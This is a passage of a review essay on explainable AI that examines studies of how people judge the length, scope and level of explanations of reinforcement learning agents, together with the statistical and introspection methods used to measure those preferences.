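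Participants had to choose one style for each situation and could not ask for more. Ehsan and colleagues list this lack of interaction as a limitation, as does *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review of the field. It could matter a good deal to the result, because someone who can ask a follow-up question might be happy with a short answer first, while someone who gets only one answer has reason to pick the fuller one.

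### What else differed between the styles

This comparison doesn't establish that people prefer explanations with a longer-term scope, because the complete view's explanations also tended to be longer and contain more information, and they came from a network trained with noise. Participants' own accounts can't reliably separate the effects of these differences.

Some of the 48 people who had more confidence in the complete view could plausibly have been reacting to its length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a chatbot's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Frogger spectators may respond in the same way.

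"Scope" also combines how much of the board an explanation covers with how far ahead in time it looks. The complete view could include more of the board, but that is different from predicting what comes next. An explanation could mention a car currently at the far edge of the screen without predicting that another may arrive in three moves, or the reverse. The study treats breadth and foresight as one thing, as did many of the participants.

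The effect of the noise is harder to assess because the complete view always included it. The noise may have led the network to produce more general sentences, or it may have had little effect.

The two styles may also have differed in accuracy. One participant in the first study had very low confidence in a focused rationale because it mentioned an object that wasn't there or put events in the wrong order. If such errors were more common in the focused view, people may have been choosing the explanation that was right. The paper gives no error rate for either style. The 2017 study checked the network's sentences against the fixed rules that had generated its training examples and found that between 69 and 80 per cent matched, depending on the map, but there were no such rules for free speech from real players.

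A follow-up could train four networks, one for each combination of view (narrow or wider) and noise (present or absent), and then select pairs of accurate rationales of similar length. The pair for the move to the right shows that such pairs can be found. Sixty-three people are enough to establish a preference between these particular sets of rationales, but the follow-up would need more than five moves, because five are a small sample of what each network might generate.

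These problems matter less for the researchers' other aim, to find out whether people would notice the intended difference between the styles. Making the styles differ in several ways at once did no harm to that aim.

### Human moves, and reasons the agent could not have had

Participants watched moves made by human players, not by the AI as the press release says. According to the 2019 paper, the researchers fed these human moves into the network to generate rationales.

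This probably made the rationales more convincing. The network had learned how people explain their moves, so its rationale for a human move may often have been close to the player's real reason. One participant said they judged understandability by whether they would have given the same reasons. That test works well for moves a person chose, but a trained agent may make moves that no person would, and the network would still have to generate a human reason for them.

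The two styles also accompanied the same moves, so participants who were more confident in the agent with the complete view had no evidence that it played better. They inferred its ability from the way it explained itself. In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) later questioned whether explanations should always encourage people to accept a system's decisions, since no system is always right. They suggest that prompting reasonable scepticism may be better in some settings.

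The preference for the complete view could be a more serious problem with a real agent. Ehsan and Riedl say that the focused view reflects what the agent considers, whereas they expected the complete view to use information that the agent doesn't. Suppose an agent sees only a 7 by 7 window, which extends three squares from the frog in each direction. The agent moves left, and the explanation from the complete view is that a log five rows ahead won't arrive in time. That can't be why the agent moved, because it couldn't see the log.

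Most participants wanted the complete view after a mistake so that they could correct the robot's reasoning. In this example, they would start by checking how the agent judges distant logs, but the fault is elsewhere. The complete view would therefore be less useful than the focused explanation, even though it would seem more useful.

The questions about mistakes and surprises didn't test this, because they concerned an imagined companion robot. Participants had no failure to diagnose, and each had to imagine how the robot would differ from a frog in a video game. Three of the six videos in the 2017 experiment did show failures, but its participants were asked only how satisfying they found the explanations.

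*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) asked 70 people to diagnose a robot's failures. The robot was supposed to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and participants had to identify why it had stopped and what would fix it. The paper criticises rationales like those used in Frogger because they don't reveal the agent's real decision process, and so can't distinguish between errors that look alike. Its own explanations stated the actual fault, which the researchers knew because they had simulated it.

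The shortest explanation gave only the failed action (the robot could not find the object). Others added the cause (the object was hidden from view), the last step the robot had completed, or both. People who learned the cause improved significantly more at identifying failures than those who learned only the failed action or received no explanation. They also improved more at choosing a remedy than people who received no explanation.

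This supports the Frogger participants' view that detail is useful after a failure, at least when it is true. Das and colleagues allowed explanations to be as long as necessary and left the trade-off between information and brevity to later work.

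## What pairwise choices and stated reasons can show

The rationales that the Frogger participants preferred were longer, but also fuller and more far-sighted, so the participants' choices alone can't show which of these properties mattered. To find out, researchers can vary the properties separately and infer from people's choices how much each one matters, or they can ask people why they chose as they did. Asking is much easier, but it only works if people know their own reasons.

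### Turning choices into weights

A standard model of pairwise choice gives each explanation a score, U, for how much people like it. The probability that someone picks explanation A over explanation B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)))

The logistic form of the Bradley–Terry model gives each explanation a score and uses the difference between two scores to predict how often people will choose one explanation over the other. If explanations A and B have equal scores, each wins half the time. If A leads by 1, it wins 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by 2, it wins 88 per cent. When a share p of participants picks A, researchers estimate its lead as ln(p / (1 − p)).

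Conjoint analysis, a method from market research, splits each score into contributions from separate properties. For explanations that differ only in level and length, the score is

U = w₁ × policy + w₂ × long

where "policy" is 1 for a policy-level explanation and 0 for an action-level one, and "long" is 1 for a long explanation and 0 for a short one. The weights w₁ and w₂ are how much each property adds to the score.

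In an invented example, suppose the true weights are 0.8 for policy level and 0.3 for length. A long policy-level explanation then scores 1.1 and a short action-level one scores 0, so the long policy-level explanation wins 75 per cent of the time. A researcher who tested only this pair could not recover the weights. A weight of 1.1 for level and 0 for length would also give 75 per cent, and so would the reverse. Other pairs separate the three possibilities:

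| Pair (share choosing the one named first) | Level 0.8, length 0.3 | Level 1.1, length 0 | Level 0, length 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long policy against short action | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Short policy against short action | 69% | 75% | 50% |
| Long action against short action | 57% | 50% | 75% |
| Short policy against long action | 62% | 75% | 25% |

The second row isolates level, because both explanations are short, and the third isolates length. The fourth sets level against length. The original pair then tests whether the weights of the two simply add up. A figure well above 75 per cent would suggest that people value length more in a policy-level explanation than in an action-level one.

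Small weights take many choices to detect. A researcher would need about 350 independent choices to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing 57 per cent from an even split, but only about 50 to distinguish 69 per cent. If each of 82 people made one choice per pair, the study would probably detect the effect of level and miss the effect of length.

The weights are also averages over people. A result of 57 per cent could mean that everyone slightly prefers long explanations, or that slightly more people strongly prefer them than strongly dislike them. Researchers can tell these apart only if each participant makes several choices.

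### A conjoint study of adverts and loans

Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues used this method in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) to study explanations of why a program had shown someone an advert or made a particular loan decision. They varied three properties. Each explanation either listed the factors behind the decision or described what would have changed it (a counterfactual). It contained three or six factors, which were either specific, such as one website, or general, such as "sports websites". The two explanations in each question differed in all three properties, but the combinations changed between questions.

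In the first study, 216 people answered six questions about adverts and six about refused loans. For adverts, six factors scored 0.65 higher than three. By the formula above, a respondent with average weights would pick six factors over three about 66 per cent of the time if nothing else differed. People also preferred six factors for loans. A second study, in which 960 people judged approved or refused loans, gave the same result except for small refused loans, where the difference wasn't significant.

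People wanted general factors for adverts and specific ones for loans, so the weight for specificity changed direction with the subject. A weight measured in a simple grid may therefore not apply to a delivery robot.

Crossing also has the limitation that it separates the effects of only those properties that researchers vary independently. Six factors take more words to list than three, so the preference for six could be a preference for more information or for greater length. The counterfactuals and the lists differed in content, but Ramon and colleagues point out that they also differed in their use of graphics, numbers and double negatives.

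Researchers would need 16 versions of each explanation of a reinforcement learning agent to separate the effects of length, amount of information, level and scope. An efficient design needs only a fraction of the 120 possible pairs, but researchers still have to write the awkward versions, such as a short explanation with many facts about distant consequences.

### Whether people know why they chose

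The 2018 survey asked participants which of four properties they had used to choose. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) give reason to doubt such answers in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. When asked for a reason, people look for a plausible cause and report it, so their answer is right only if that cause happens to be the real one.

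In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about position directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice. The researchers also found a position effect when 378 people chose among four different nightgowns.

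People can also make the opposite mistake and cite something that didn't influence them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted that it would. Both groups seem to have relied on a common belief about what makes writing moving. Similarly, a participant who believes that good explanations are thorough might tick "ample information" whether or not the amount of information influenced their choice.

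Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in their evidence. They had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and others may have been right that something else mattered more. The stocking study also can't show which individuals were mistaken, since some people who picked the right-most pair would have picked it in any position.

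### Reasons for a choice nobody made

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect when people give false reasons for their choices. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen instead.

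Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13 per cent) at the time. Including the switches that people later said they had noticed raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. People noticed more switches when they could look for as long as they liked than when they had two or five seconds, but they did no better when the faces were less alike. The lead researcher, Petter Johansson, told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out that people noticed the switch but were afraid to mention it.

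Three raters compared the reasons people gave after switches with their reasons after ordinary choices, without knowing which were which, and found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion. Some participants praised a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others evidently kept some real memory of their choice, because they gave a reason that fitted only the woman they had chosen, for instance that she was smiling, while holding a photograph of a solemn face.

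The experiment shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they didn't make. It doesn't show how often their explanations of real choices are wrong, because Johansson and colleagues had no independent measure of why anyone preferred a face. People comparing two written explanations may also know their reasons better than people choosing between faces, because they read both explanations and judge them by a stated criterion.

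### Evidence that people often do know

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely people's reported reasons match their choices. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described in a table by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers fitted choice models to these choices and compared the fitted weights with the reported ones.

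The average correlation for a participant was 0.80 in one study of choices between homes and 0.86 in a second that used different pairs of homes. In a third study, about films, it was 0.57. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which made accurate reporting easy, but the correlations without them were still 0.75 and 0.82.

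The participants might have guessed their weights from common sense or by remembering what they had chosen. To test this, Morris and colleagues paid other people to work out the weights from each participant's choices. The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. Participants therefore seem to have known something about their reasons that an outsider could not infer.

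Morris and colleagues think that earlier studies of this kind of choice underestimated people by assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes in the same way. Only 40 per cent of their own participants did so. The rest used shortcuts, such as counting the attributes on which each home was better.

However, the conditions favoured accurate reports, because the table labelled every attribute and participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Explanations of an agent don't have labels for length or scope, and Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of less explicit attributes.

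The two sides disagree less about preference studies than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report an influence accurately if it was both noticeable and plausible, such as the size of a home. People probably also notice whether an explanation covers one move or a whole strategy. They may not notice a few extra words, and they are unlikely to suspect that they chose an explanation because it was on the right of the screen. Researchers can control for screen position by randomising which side each explanation appears on.

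Asking people for their reasons soon after each choice may also help. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of the debate about introspection. Ericsson and Simon put more trust in reports of thoughts people still have in mind than in later answers about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allowed that people might do better if someone interrupted them while they were deciding.

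### Ticked lists and free text

Researchers can ask people to tick reasons on a list or to write their own. A list gives everyone the same options and is easy to count, but it suggests answers. Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments illustrates the difference. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words. Memorising "ocean–moon" made students more likely to say "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent.

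When the researchers asked students an open question about why they had given each answer, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs. When asked specifically about the pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably had an effect. These reports were also unreliable, because for some words nobody reported an influence, while for others the number of people who reported one was more than twice the number the researchers estimated had been influenced.

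An open question about why people chose an explanation can therefore miss a real influence, and a direct question that lists possible reasons can prompt them to claim an influence that wasn't there. Researchers could measure the second error by adding to the list a property on which the two explanations don't differ. The share of people who tick it would show how readily they accept a suggestion.

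A list of attributes can also leave out the one that matters most. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed a dataset in which 1,396 people rated the importance of several attributes, such as being factual or helpful, and then rated chatbot answers. The questions didn't mention length, but of all the text features the researchers measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, a one-standard-deviation increase in length went with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, after allowing for the other features.

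People did raise length in their own words. Those who asked for shorter answers in their comments on other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. Chen and colleagues identified these requests with automatic rules, which they checked against a human coder. About three-quarters of the comments the rules flagged did ask for shorter or longer answers, but the rules found only about a fifth of all such requests. A researcher who relied on similar rules would greatly underestimate how many people cared about length.

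The reasons people give can be too vague for human coders to interpret precisely. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), a study of explanations of algorithmic decisions, 524 of 698 participants justified their preferences by naming properties of the explanations. The most common was "easy" (126 times), followed by "clear" (66). "Detailed" appeared 34 times. A participant who calls an explanation "easy" might mean that it has few words, few facts or familiar vocabulary, and a coder can't tell which.

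The two formats work best together, with the open question first so that the list can't influence the answer. Morris and colleagues used this order but didn't analyse the written answers in their paper. People coding the written answers should not know which explanation each participant preferred, or they may read the expected reason into an ambiguous answer.

### Liking short explanations and choosing them

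People can also state their preferences before they have a choice to justify. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, asked 17 people whether they generally preferred short or detailed explanations, and ones that gave reasons or ones that offered solutions. The participants, recruited through personal contacts, then ranked explanations of puzzling events in an automated home and office.

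The system followed fixed rules, such as turning on a lamp after 5 p.m., so it was not a reinforcement learning agent. The study is still relevant because it compares what people say they like with what they choose.

Each participant saw six scenes. In one, the lights in a room were at 70 per cent brightness. The causal explanation was that only one person was in the room. The counterfactual explanation was that the lights would be at full brightness if someone had connected a device to the projector. Participants ranked these two explanations and a third option, no explanation, from best to worst.

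Neither type of explanation was a clear favourite. Participants put causal explanations first slightly more often, but also put them last more often. They preferred causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change what the system was doing. Afterwards, they rated the language of the causal explanations much clearer (4.24 against 2.94), but rated the content of the counterfactual ones slightly more useful (3.65 against 3.53).

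Trapp and colleagues report that participants' stated preferences correlated strongly with their rankings. Those who said they liked shorter, solution-oriented explanations tended to rank counterfactual ones first, and those who liked longer, reason-oriented explanations tended to choose causal ones. This looks like evidence that people who say they like short explanations go on to choose them.

But the counterfactual and causal explanations were about the same length overall, totaling 91 and 92 words across the six scenes. The counterfactual explanation was shorter in three scenes and longer in the other three, so a participant who always chose the shorter one would have picked each type three times.

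The wish for a solution may explain the pattern instead. If the people who liked short explanations were mostly the same people who wanted solutions, they would have chosen counterfactual explanations for their content, and their preference for brevity would have correlated with the choice without influencing it. The wording of the question may have added to the confusion, because "short or detailed" combines length with amount of information.

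With 17 participants, one or two people could noticeably change the result for a group. Trapp and colleagues give the counts for each group only in a chart and report no significance test. Their data could be used to test stated preferences more directly, by checking whether the people who said they liked short explanations picked the shorter one in each scene, whichever type it was.

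## Experiments that vary how much an explanation contains

People who say they like "short" explanations may mean different sizes. Researchers can instead set the size of each explanation beforehand and measure how quickly and accurately people use it. Narayanan and colleagues did this in 2022 with policy-level explanations. Their main aim was to compare contrastive explanations with complete ones, but they made both types in two sizes, so their study also shows how size affects people's speed and accuracy.

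### Predicting Bob from a tree

The study used a 20-by-20 maze with some squares blocked. An agent called Bob could move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Participants saw Bob's position on a map, along with a decision tree describing his policy, and had to predict his next move. A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether Bob's horizontal position is below 5 or whether the square above him is blocked. The reader starts at the top and follows the answers down to an end point, called a leaf.

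Every leaf of a complete tree gives a move, while some leaves of a contrastive tree instead read "same as Alice". Alice was another player, and participants had memorised her rule, which was to move up if the vertical position is below 10, move down otherwise, and stay put if the way is blocked. Participants had to answer five practice questions about her correctly before they could start, and 50 of the 51 people in the final analysis passed a memory check halfway through.

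Suppose Bob moves right in the five left-most columns and copies Alice everywhere else. A complete tree has to include Alice's rule, so it needs five leaves, while a contrastive tree needs only two. But the contrastive tree isn't always smaller. If Bob moves up everywhere, the complete tree has one leaf, while the contrastive tree needs three because it has to separate the squares where Alice also moves up from those where she doesn't.

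The researchers generated Bob's policies from random rules about position rather than by training, so participants couldn't work out a sensible move without the tree. They kept only policies for which both trees gave the right answer in at least 99 per cent of test states.

### Four combinations of size

Small trees had 4 or 5 leaves and a depth of 3, meaning the farthest leaf was three steps from the top. Large trees had 9 or 10 leaves and a depth of 5.

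Narayanan and colleagues chose policies by the sizes of their complete and contrastive trees, so that a difference in reading time between the two types couldn't simply be due to contrastive trees being smaller on average. They used two policies for each of four combinations: both trees small, both large, only the complete tree large, and only the contrastive tree large. Any difference between trees of the same size comes from their type, while comparing trees of different sizes shows whether a smaller size can make up for a less effective type. It also matters that both trees describe the same policies, because policies that fit into a small tree may be easier to follow for other reasons.

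The combinations also help separate length from amount of information. For someone who remembers Alice's rule, the two trees for one policy convey the same moves, so they can differ in length without differing in information. But a large complete tree and a small complete tree describe different policies, and the large one contains more rules, so it is both longer and more informative.

The researchers recruited 87 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They excluded 36 who could not answer all the practice questions correctly within two attempts. The results therefore describe people who can read a decision tree reasonably well, and larger trees might have given the others more trouble. The researchers also dropped eight of 204 pairs of answers because someone had taken over two minutes, but this did not change the statistical conclusions.

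### Smaller trees that saved no time

The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so they used response time as their main measure. The table below gives the results, with p-values for time and difficulty. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two types were equivalent.

| Tree sizes | Response time | Rated difficulty | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
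|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | No significant difference (0.052) | Complete easier (0.002) | 86% | 80% |
| Complete small, contrastive large | Complete faster (0.004) | Complete easier (0.011) | 83% | 72% |
| Both large | Complete faster (below 0.01) | No significant difference (0.11) | 90% | 80% |
| Complete large, contrastive small | No significant difference (0.68) | No significant difference (0.23) | 84% | 92% |

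Whenever the complete tree was no larger than the contrastive tree, it did significantly better on time, difficulty or both. The most surprising result is in the last row, where the contrastive tree described the same policy with about half as many leaves, but people were still no faster with it.

Participants were more often right with it, but none of the differences was significant. With only about 50 answers per cell, the study could easily have missed a real advantage of eight percentage points. Narayanan and colleagues expect contrastive trees to do better against complete trees much larger than the ones they tested, which had to fit on a screen.

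They suggest that contrastive trees did worse because people had to keep Alice's rule in mind. The appendix lists a test of "contrast reference impact", which found no significant effect (p = 0.60), but the paper doesn't describe the test. Its name suggests that it compared questions that led to "same as Alice" with questions that led directly to a move. If so, applying the rule took no detectable extra time, and the burden would have to affect both kinds of question, as keeping the rule ready in case it was needed would.

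The comparison between two large trees is significant whether p is 0.007, as in the main text, or 0.00007, as in the appendix. The main text probably contains a typo, because both report the same test statistic (t = −4.33), which with about 50 people corresponds to the appendix's figure.

### What extra size cost

The appendix also compares large trees with small ones of the same type, presumably on response time. Size had a clear effect for contrastive trees (p = 0.000004), while the p-value for complete trees was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

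However, the researchers ran 16 tests, so one or two may have passed the usual limit by luck. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values and sets stricter limits for the smallest ones. The limit for the complete trees was 0.022, and their result didn't pass. After correction, larger size clearly slowed readers only for contrastive trees.

These results do not show that complete trees can grow without a downside. The effect for complete trees pointed in the same direction as the effect for contrastive trees, and the researchers did not test whether it was smaller. If the two estimates are about equally precise, the difference between them is borderline significant.

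### A preference without a direction

At the end, participants compared the two types of explanation directly. The appendix lists a significant preference (p = 0.00001), but the paper never states which type they preferred.

The majority was 41 to 10, which can be worked out from the chi-square statistic of 18.84. For a choice between two options, this statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by the number of people. With 51 people, a difference of 31 gives 18.84.

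The 41 probably preferred complete trees. Their preference is one of the table's significant results, which, according to a note to the table, generally suggest that complete explanations are less demanding. The paper's statement that complete explanations are "often preferred" doesn't show which trees they preferred, because it seems to refer to response times and difficulty ratings.

Every participant saw two small and two large trees of each type, so size is unlikely to explain why one type did better. The result is therefore about contrast and can't show whether people prefer small or large trees.

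### Extra lines and defined concepts

More direct evidence on length comes from experiments that did not involve agents. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested explanations of food and medicine recommendations for imaginary aliens. They chose aliens so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about food or medicine. (Menaka Narayanan led this study and Sanjana Narayanan led the maze study. Finale Doshi-Velez worked on both.)

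Each explanation was a list of if-then rules, for example that if it is a rainy weekend, the alien wants vegetables. Participants checked whether a recommendation was consistent with the rules. The researchers recruited 600 people for six experiments, two of which compared explanations of 2, 6 and 10 lines.

Each additional line added 3.8 seconds to the response time for food and 3.3 seconds for medicine, so going from two lines to ten would add about 30 seconds for food and 26 for medicine. Eight extra lines also lowered people's ratings of the explanation by about 1.3 points on a 10-point scale for food and 1.5 for medicine. Length had much less effect on accuracy, perhaps because people who found an explanation difficult took longer over it.

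Another pair of experiments tested whether it helps to define a concept once and then refer to it by name. One explanation defined "windy" as checking the news or coughing, and used the word in a later rule. People were 12 to 15 seconds faster when the whole condition was written out where it was needed, although the researchers had expected the definitions to save time.

"Same as Alice" is a similar shorthand. It replaces several branches of a tree with three words, but the reader has to remember what those words stand for. This could be why halving the tree's size saved no time, although nobody has tested the two kinds of shorthand together.

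*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiments to two more tasks: predicting a recommendation, and judging whether it would still be right if one detail changed. The study recruited 900 people and kept 367 after exclusions. Each extra concept added about six seconds to response time, while each extra line added only about one, much less than in 2018. Explanation size had no significant effect on accuracy.

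Difficulty ratings largely followed response time, which Lage and colleagues take as a sign that people's opinions may reflect how usable an explanation is. But they also point out that workers on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they finish faster. Participants may therefore dislike an explanation that takes longer to use because it costs them money, and people without that incentive might judge it differently. The maze study also recruited on Mechanical Turk, so the same concern applies to its difficulty ratings.

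### Participants who stopped reading

Explanations can also be so long that people don't finish them. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of answering questions about a reinforcement learning agent that drives a taxi around a small grid. PolicyExplainer, the interactive system introduced in the paper, shows the relevant features of a state as a diagram. Hayes and Shah's text method lists every condition under which the agent takes an action.

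Ten computer science students used both systems and said when they thought they had understood each explanation. Several gave up on the text, and one said, "I felt like giving up while doing the tasks". The table shows the average times.

| Question | Diagram | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent take this action? | 39.7 s | 97.8 s |
| Why not another action? | 58.5 s | 86.9 s |
| When does it take this action? | 56.2 s | 55.8 s |

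The text times come only from trials that people completed. The abandoned trials were presumably the hardest, so the averages make the text look quicker to read than it was, and the tie in the last row may not be real.

All ten students preferred the diagrams, and four mentioned how succinct they were. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how easy the explanations were to understand, no student rated the diagrams below 6 or the text above 5.

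This result doesn't show how much of the preference was due to length, because Mishra and colleagues also changed the medium, and students could consult other parts of PolicyExplainer while reading its explanations. A short text would have been a useful third option. The students also decided for themselves when they had understood, and the researchers didn't check whether they were right. The study does show that a complete list of conditions can be more than even motivated readers will tolerate in a simple grid.

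### Short and long messages during a rescue

*Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation* (Zhou, 2023), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, used much shorter explanations, but its 42 participants had to read them while playing a search-and-rescue game with a software partner. The partner followed a fixed program and was not a reinforcement learning agent. Mark Neerincx, who co-wrote the 2018 survey, advised the thesis.

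The partner sent a message whenever it found an obstacle or a victim. The shorter version described the situation and made a suggestion. In one example, the partner said it had found a large rock in a certain room and suggested removing it together. In the longer version, the partner added that it could remove the rock alone. It also said how many seconds they would save by working together and what it would do if the player agreed. The longer message has 54 words and the shorter one 17, so length and amount of information increased together.

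Everyone played once with each version, in random order. The amount of information had no significant effect on workload (p = 0.98), team score (p = 0.96), trust or satisfaction with the explanations. Average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5, which left little room for either version to do better. Players could also do much of the work alone, and the shorter messages already contained what they needed to cooperate.

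Yet when Zhou asked participants which partner they preferred, half (21 people) chose the one with shorter messages, a sixth (7 people) chose the one with longer messages, and a third had no preference. If those with a preference had been equally likely to choose either partner, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 1 in 80 studies. Zhou thinks the question may have led participants to think there was a difference.

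The reasons people gave support that suspicion. Of the 28 people who had a preference, 12 gave a reason unrelated to the messages, such as that one robot moved faster, although the robots differed only in their messages. Some of these people may have been looking for a reason after the fact, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. Even so, length and density were the most common topics in suggestions for improving the messages.

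Zhou also divided the players by gaming expertise, expecting experts to want more information. None of the 14 beginners preferred the longer messages, but according to the thesis, half of the 16 intermediate players and 58 per cent of the 12 experts did. That would be 15 people, but the overall figures show only 7. The numbers would match if half of the intermediate players had actually preferred the shorter messages. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the thesis is weak evidence that experts want more information.

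### Why people can want more and still be slowed by it

These results seem to conflict with the 2018 survey, in which people preferred ample information, and with the study by Ramon and colleagues, in which people wanted six factors instead of three. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) reports a direct preference for shorter explanations. Participants judged explanations of meeting times that a program had chosen for several people. They preferred explanations that cited two people's wishes to those that cited three, and their preference was much stronger when they compared two with four.

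The same preference for information can produce both results if time spent reading also counts against an explanation. In the invented example below, each additional fact adds value, but less than the one before, and takes five seconds to read. Each second of reading subtracts 0.05 points of value for an unhurried reader and 0.5 for a hurried one.

| Facts | Value of the facts | Reading time | Net value, unhurried | Net value, hurried |
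|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 s | 9.75 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 10 s | 15.5 | 11 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 s | 19 | 10 |
| 8 | 22 | 40 s | 20 | 2 |

Both readers value the facts equally, but the unhurried reader would choose eight and the hurried reader two. A survey respondent comparing two explanations is probably closer to the unhurried reader, since they have no particular reason to hurry. A player with victims to rescue is closer to the hurried reader.

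The value of an extra fact also depends on what people need it for. In the maze, participants used each tree for only one prediction, which required a single path from the top to a leaf, so the other branches made the tree bigger without helping. If they had used the same tree to predict Bob's moves from 20 squares, those branches would have been useful, and the time spent learning the tree would have been spread over more answers. Similarly, most rules in a long list about an alien apply to situations other than the one in question. These experiments measure the drawbacks of extra content but give participants little chance to benefit from it.

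Extra information can be worthwhile in other tasks. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues that found more complete explanations of a recommendation system were important for giving people an accurate idea of how it worked. They also cite research by Adrian Bussone and colleagues on medical decision support, which found that overly detailed explanations increased trust but made people rely on the system too much. People who like detail can therefore end up choosing explanations that help them or ones that only reassure them.

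Preferences can also differ between scenarios in the same study. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, participants significantly preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others. They had no significant preference in a fifth, and in the sixth their opinions were split between the two extremes. Overall, they did not rate the contrastive explanations higher for quality, even though these were shorter.

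None of these studies tested the same explanations with and without time pressure, which would be the most direct way to test whether the time and effort of reading account for the conflicting preferences. Zhou proposes a similar follow-up to test whether people dislike long explanations because of time pressure, the mental effort they require, or the first impression of a long text.

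## Rankings and ratings of action-level and policy-level explanations

The experiments on size could not test the 2018 survey's main result, a preference for policy-level over action-level explanations, because they didn't compare the two. Later studies have collected rankings and ratings of explanations of reinforcement learning agents, often from larger samples, but most compare formats within one level, such as text and video. A few include both levels, but the explanations in those studies also differ in other ways.

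Ofra Amir of the Technion in Israel co-wrote four of the studies below. They share several techniques and adapt their satisfaction questions from the same questionnaire, which makes them easier to compare.

### A written summary against video highlights

The largest majority comes from a comparison of two policy-level explanations. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) introduced SySLLM, which uses a large language model to describe an agent's policy in words. A program first turns each step of the agent's recorded behaviour into text, for instance that the agent is facing a locked door with a key to its left and moves forward. The language model then receives these descriptions and an outline of the task, and writes a short summary of the recurring patterns. If the record is too long to process at once, the method summarises it in parts and then summarises the summaries.

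The alternative was HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an earlier method by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir that shows video clips of important moments. In the original version, the importance of a state is the gap between the agent's best and worst action values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If the best action is worth 10 and the worst is worth 9, the choice matters little and the moment is unlikely to become a clip. If the worst action is instead worth −50, the moment is a good candidate. The "DIV" version also avoids clips that look too similar.

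Admoni and colleagues analysed answers from 192 of the 200 people they recruited. The agents had to find a key in a small grid and unlock a door. Each participant watched a two-minute video of one agent, which could see either a 7 by 7 area or a 3 by 3 area. Participants then rated a written summary and a set of highlights on eight seven-point scales, and said which better reflected the agent's policy.

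The text received higher ratings than the videos on all eight scales, and 75.5 per cent of participants favoured it when asked directly. Allowing for chance, the true figure is probably between 69 and 82 per cent. Participants also rated how strongly they preferred one format, on a scale where 4 was neutral and 7 presumably meant a strong preference for the text. The average was 5.97, which suggests that some of the quarter who did not favour the text were neutral. If they had all leaned towards the videos, nearly everyone else would have had to choose 7 to produce that average, and the answers would have been more spread out than the paper reports.

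Participants' comments suggest they liked the text because it gave reasons. One participant noticed that the agent "seems to turn random corners" in the video and wrote that the summary explained why. According to Admoni and colleagues, people who saw the highlights had to work out such reasons for themselves.

The result therefore partly reflects content as well as medium. For example, the summary of the short-sighted agent included the claim that its decisions depended heavily on what was in its immediate field of vision, which a viewer could only guess from clips. The text also drew on 50 complete runs, while the highlights consisted of 20 short clips. Comparing the text with a narrated video that made the same claims would show how much of the preference was for reading over watching.

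The order of the tasks may also have favored the text summary. All participants had watched two minutes of the agent before they saw either summary, so more footage would add little, whereas a written account offered something new. Someone who had never seen the agent might find the clips more useful.

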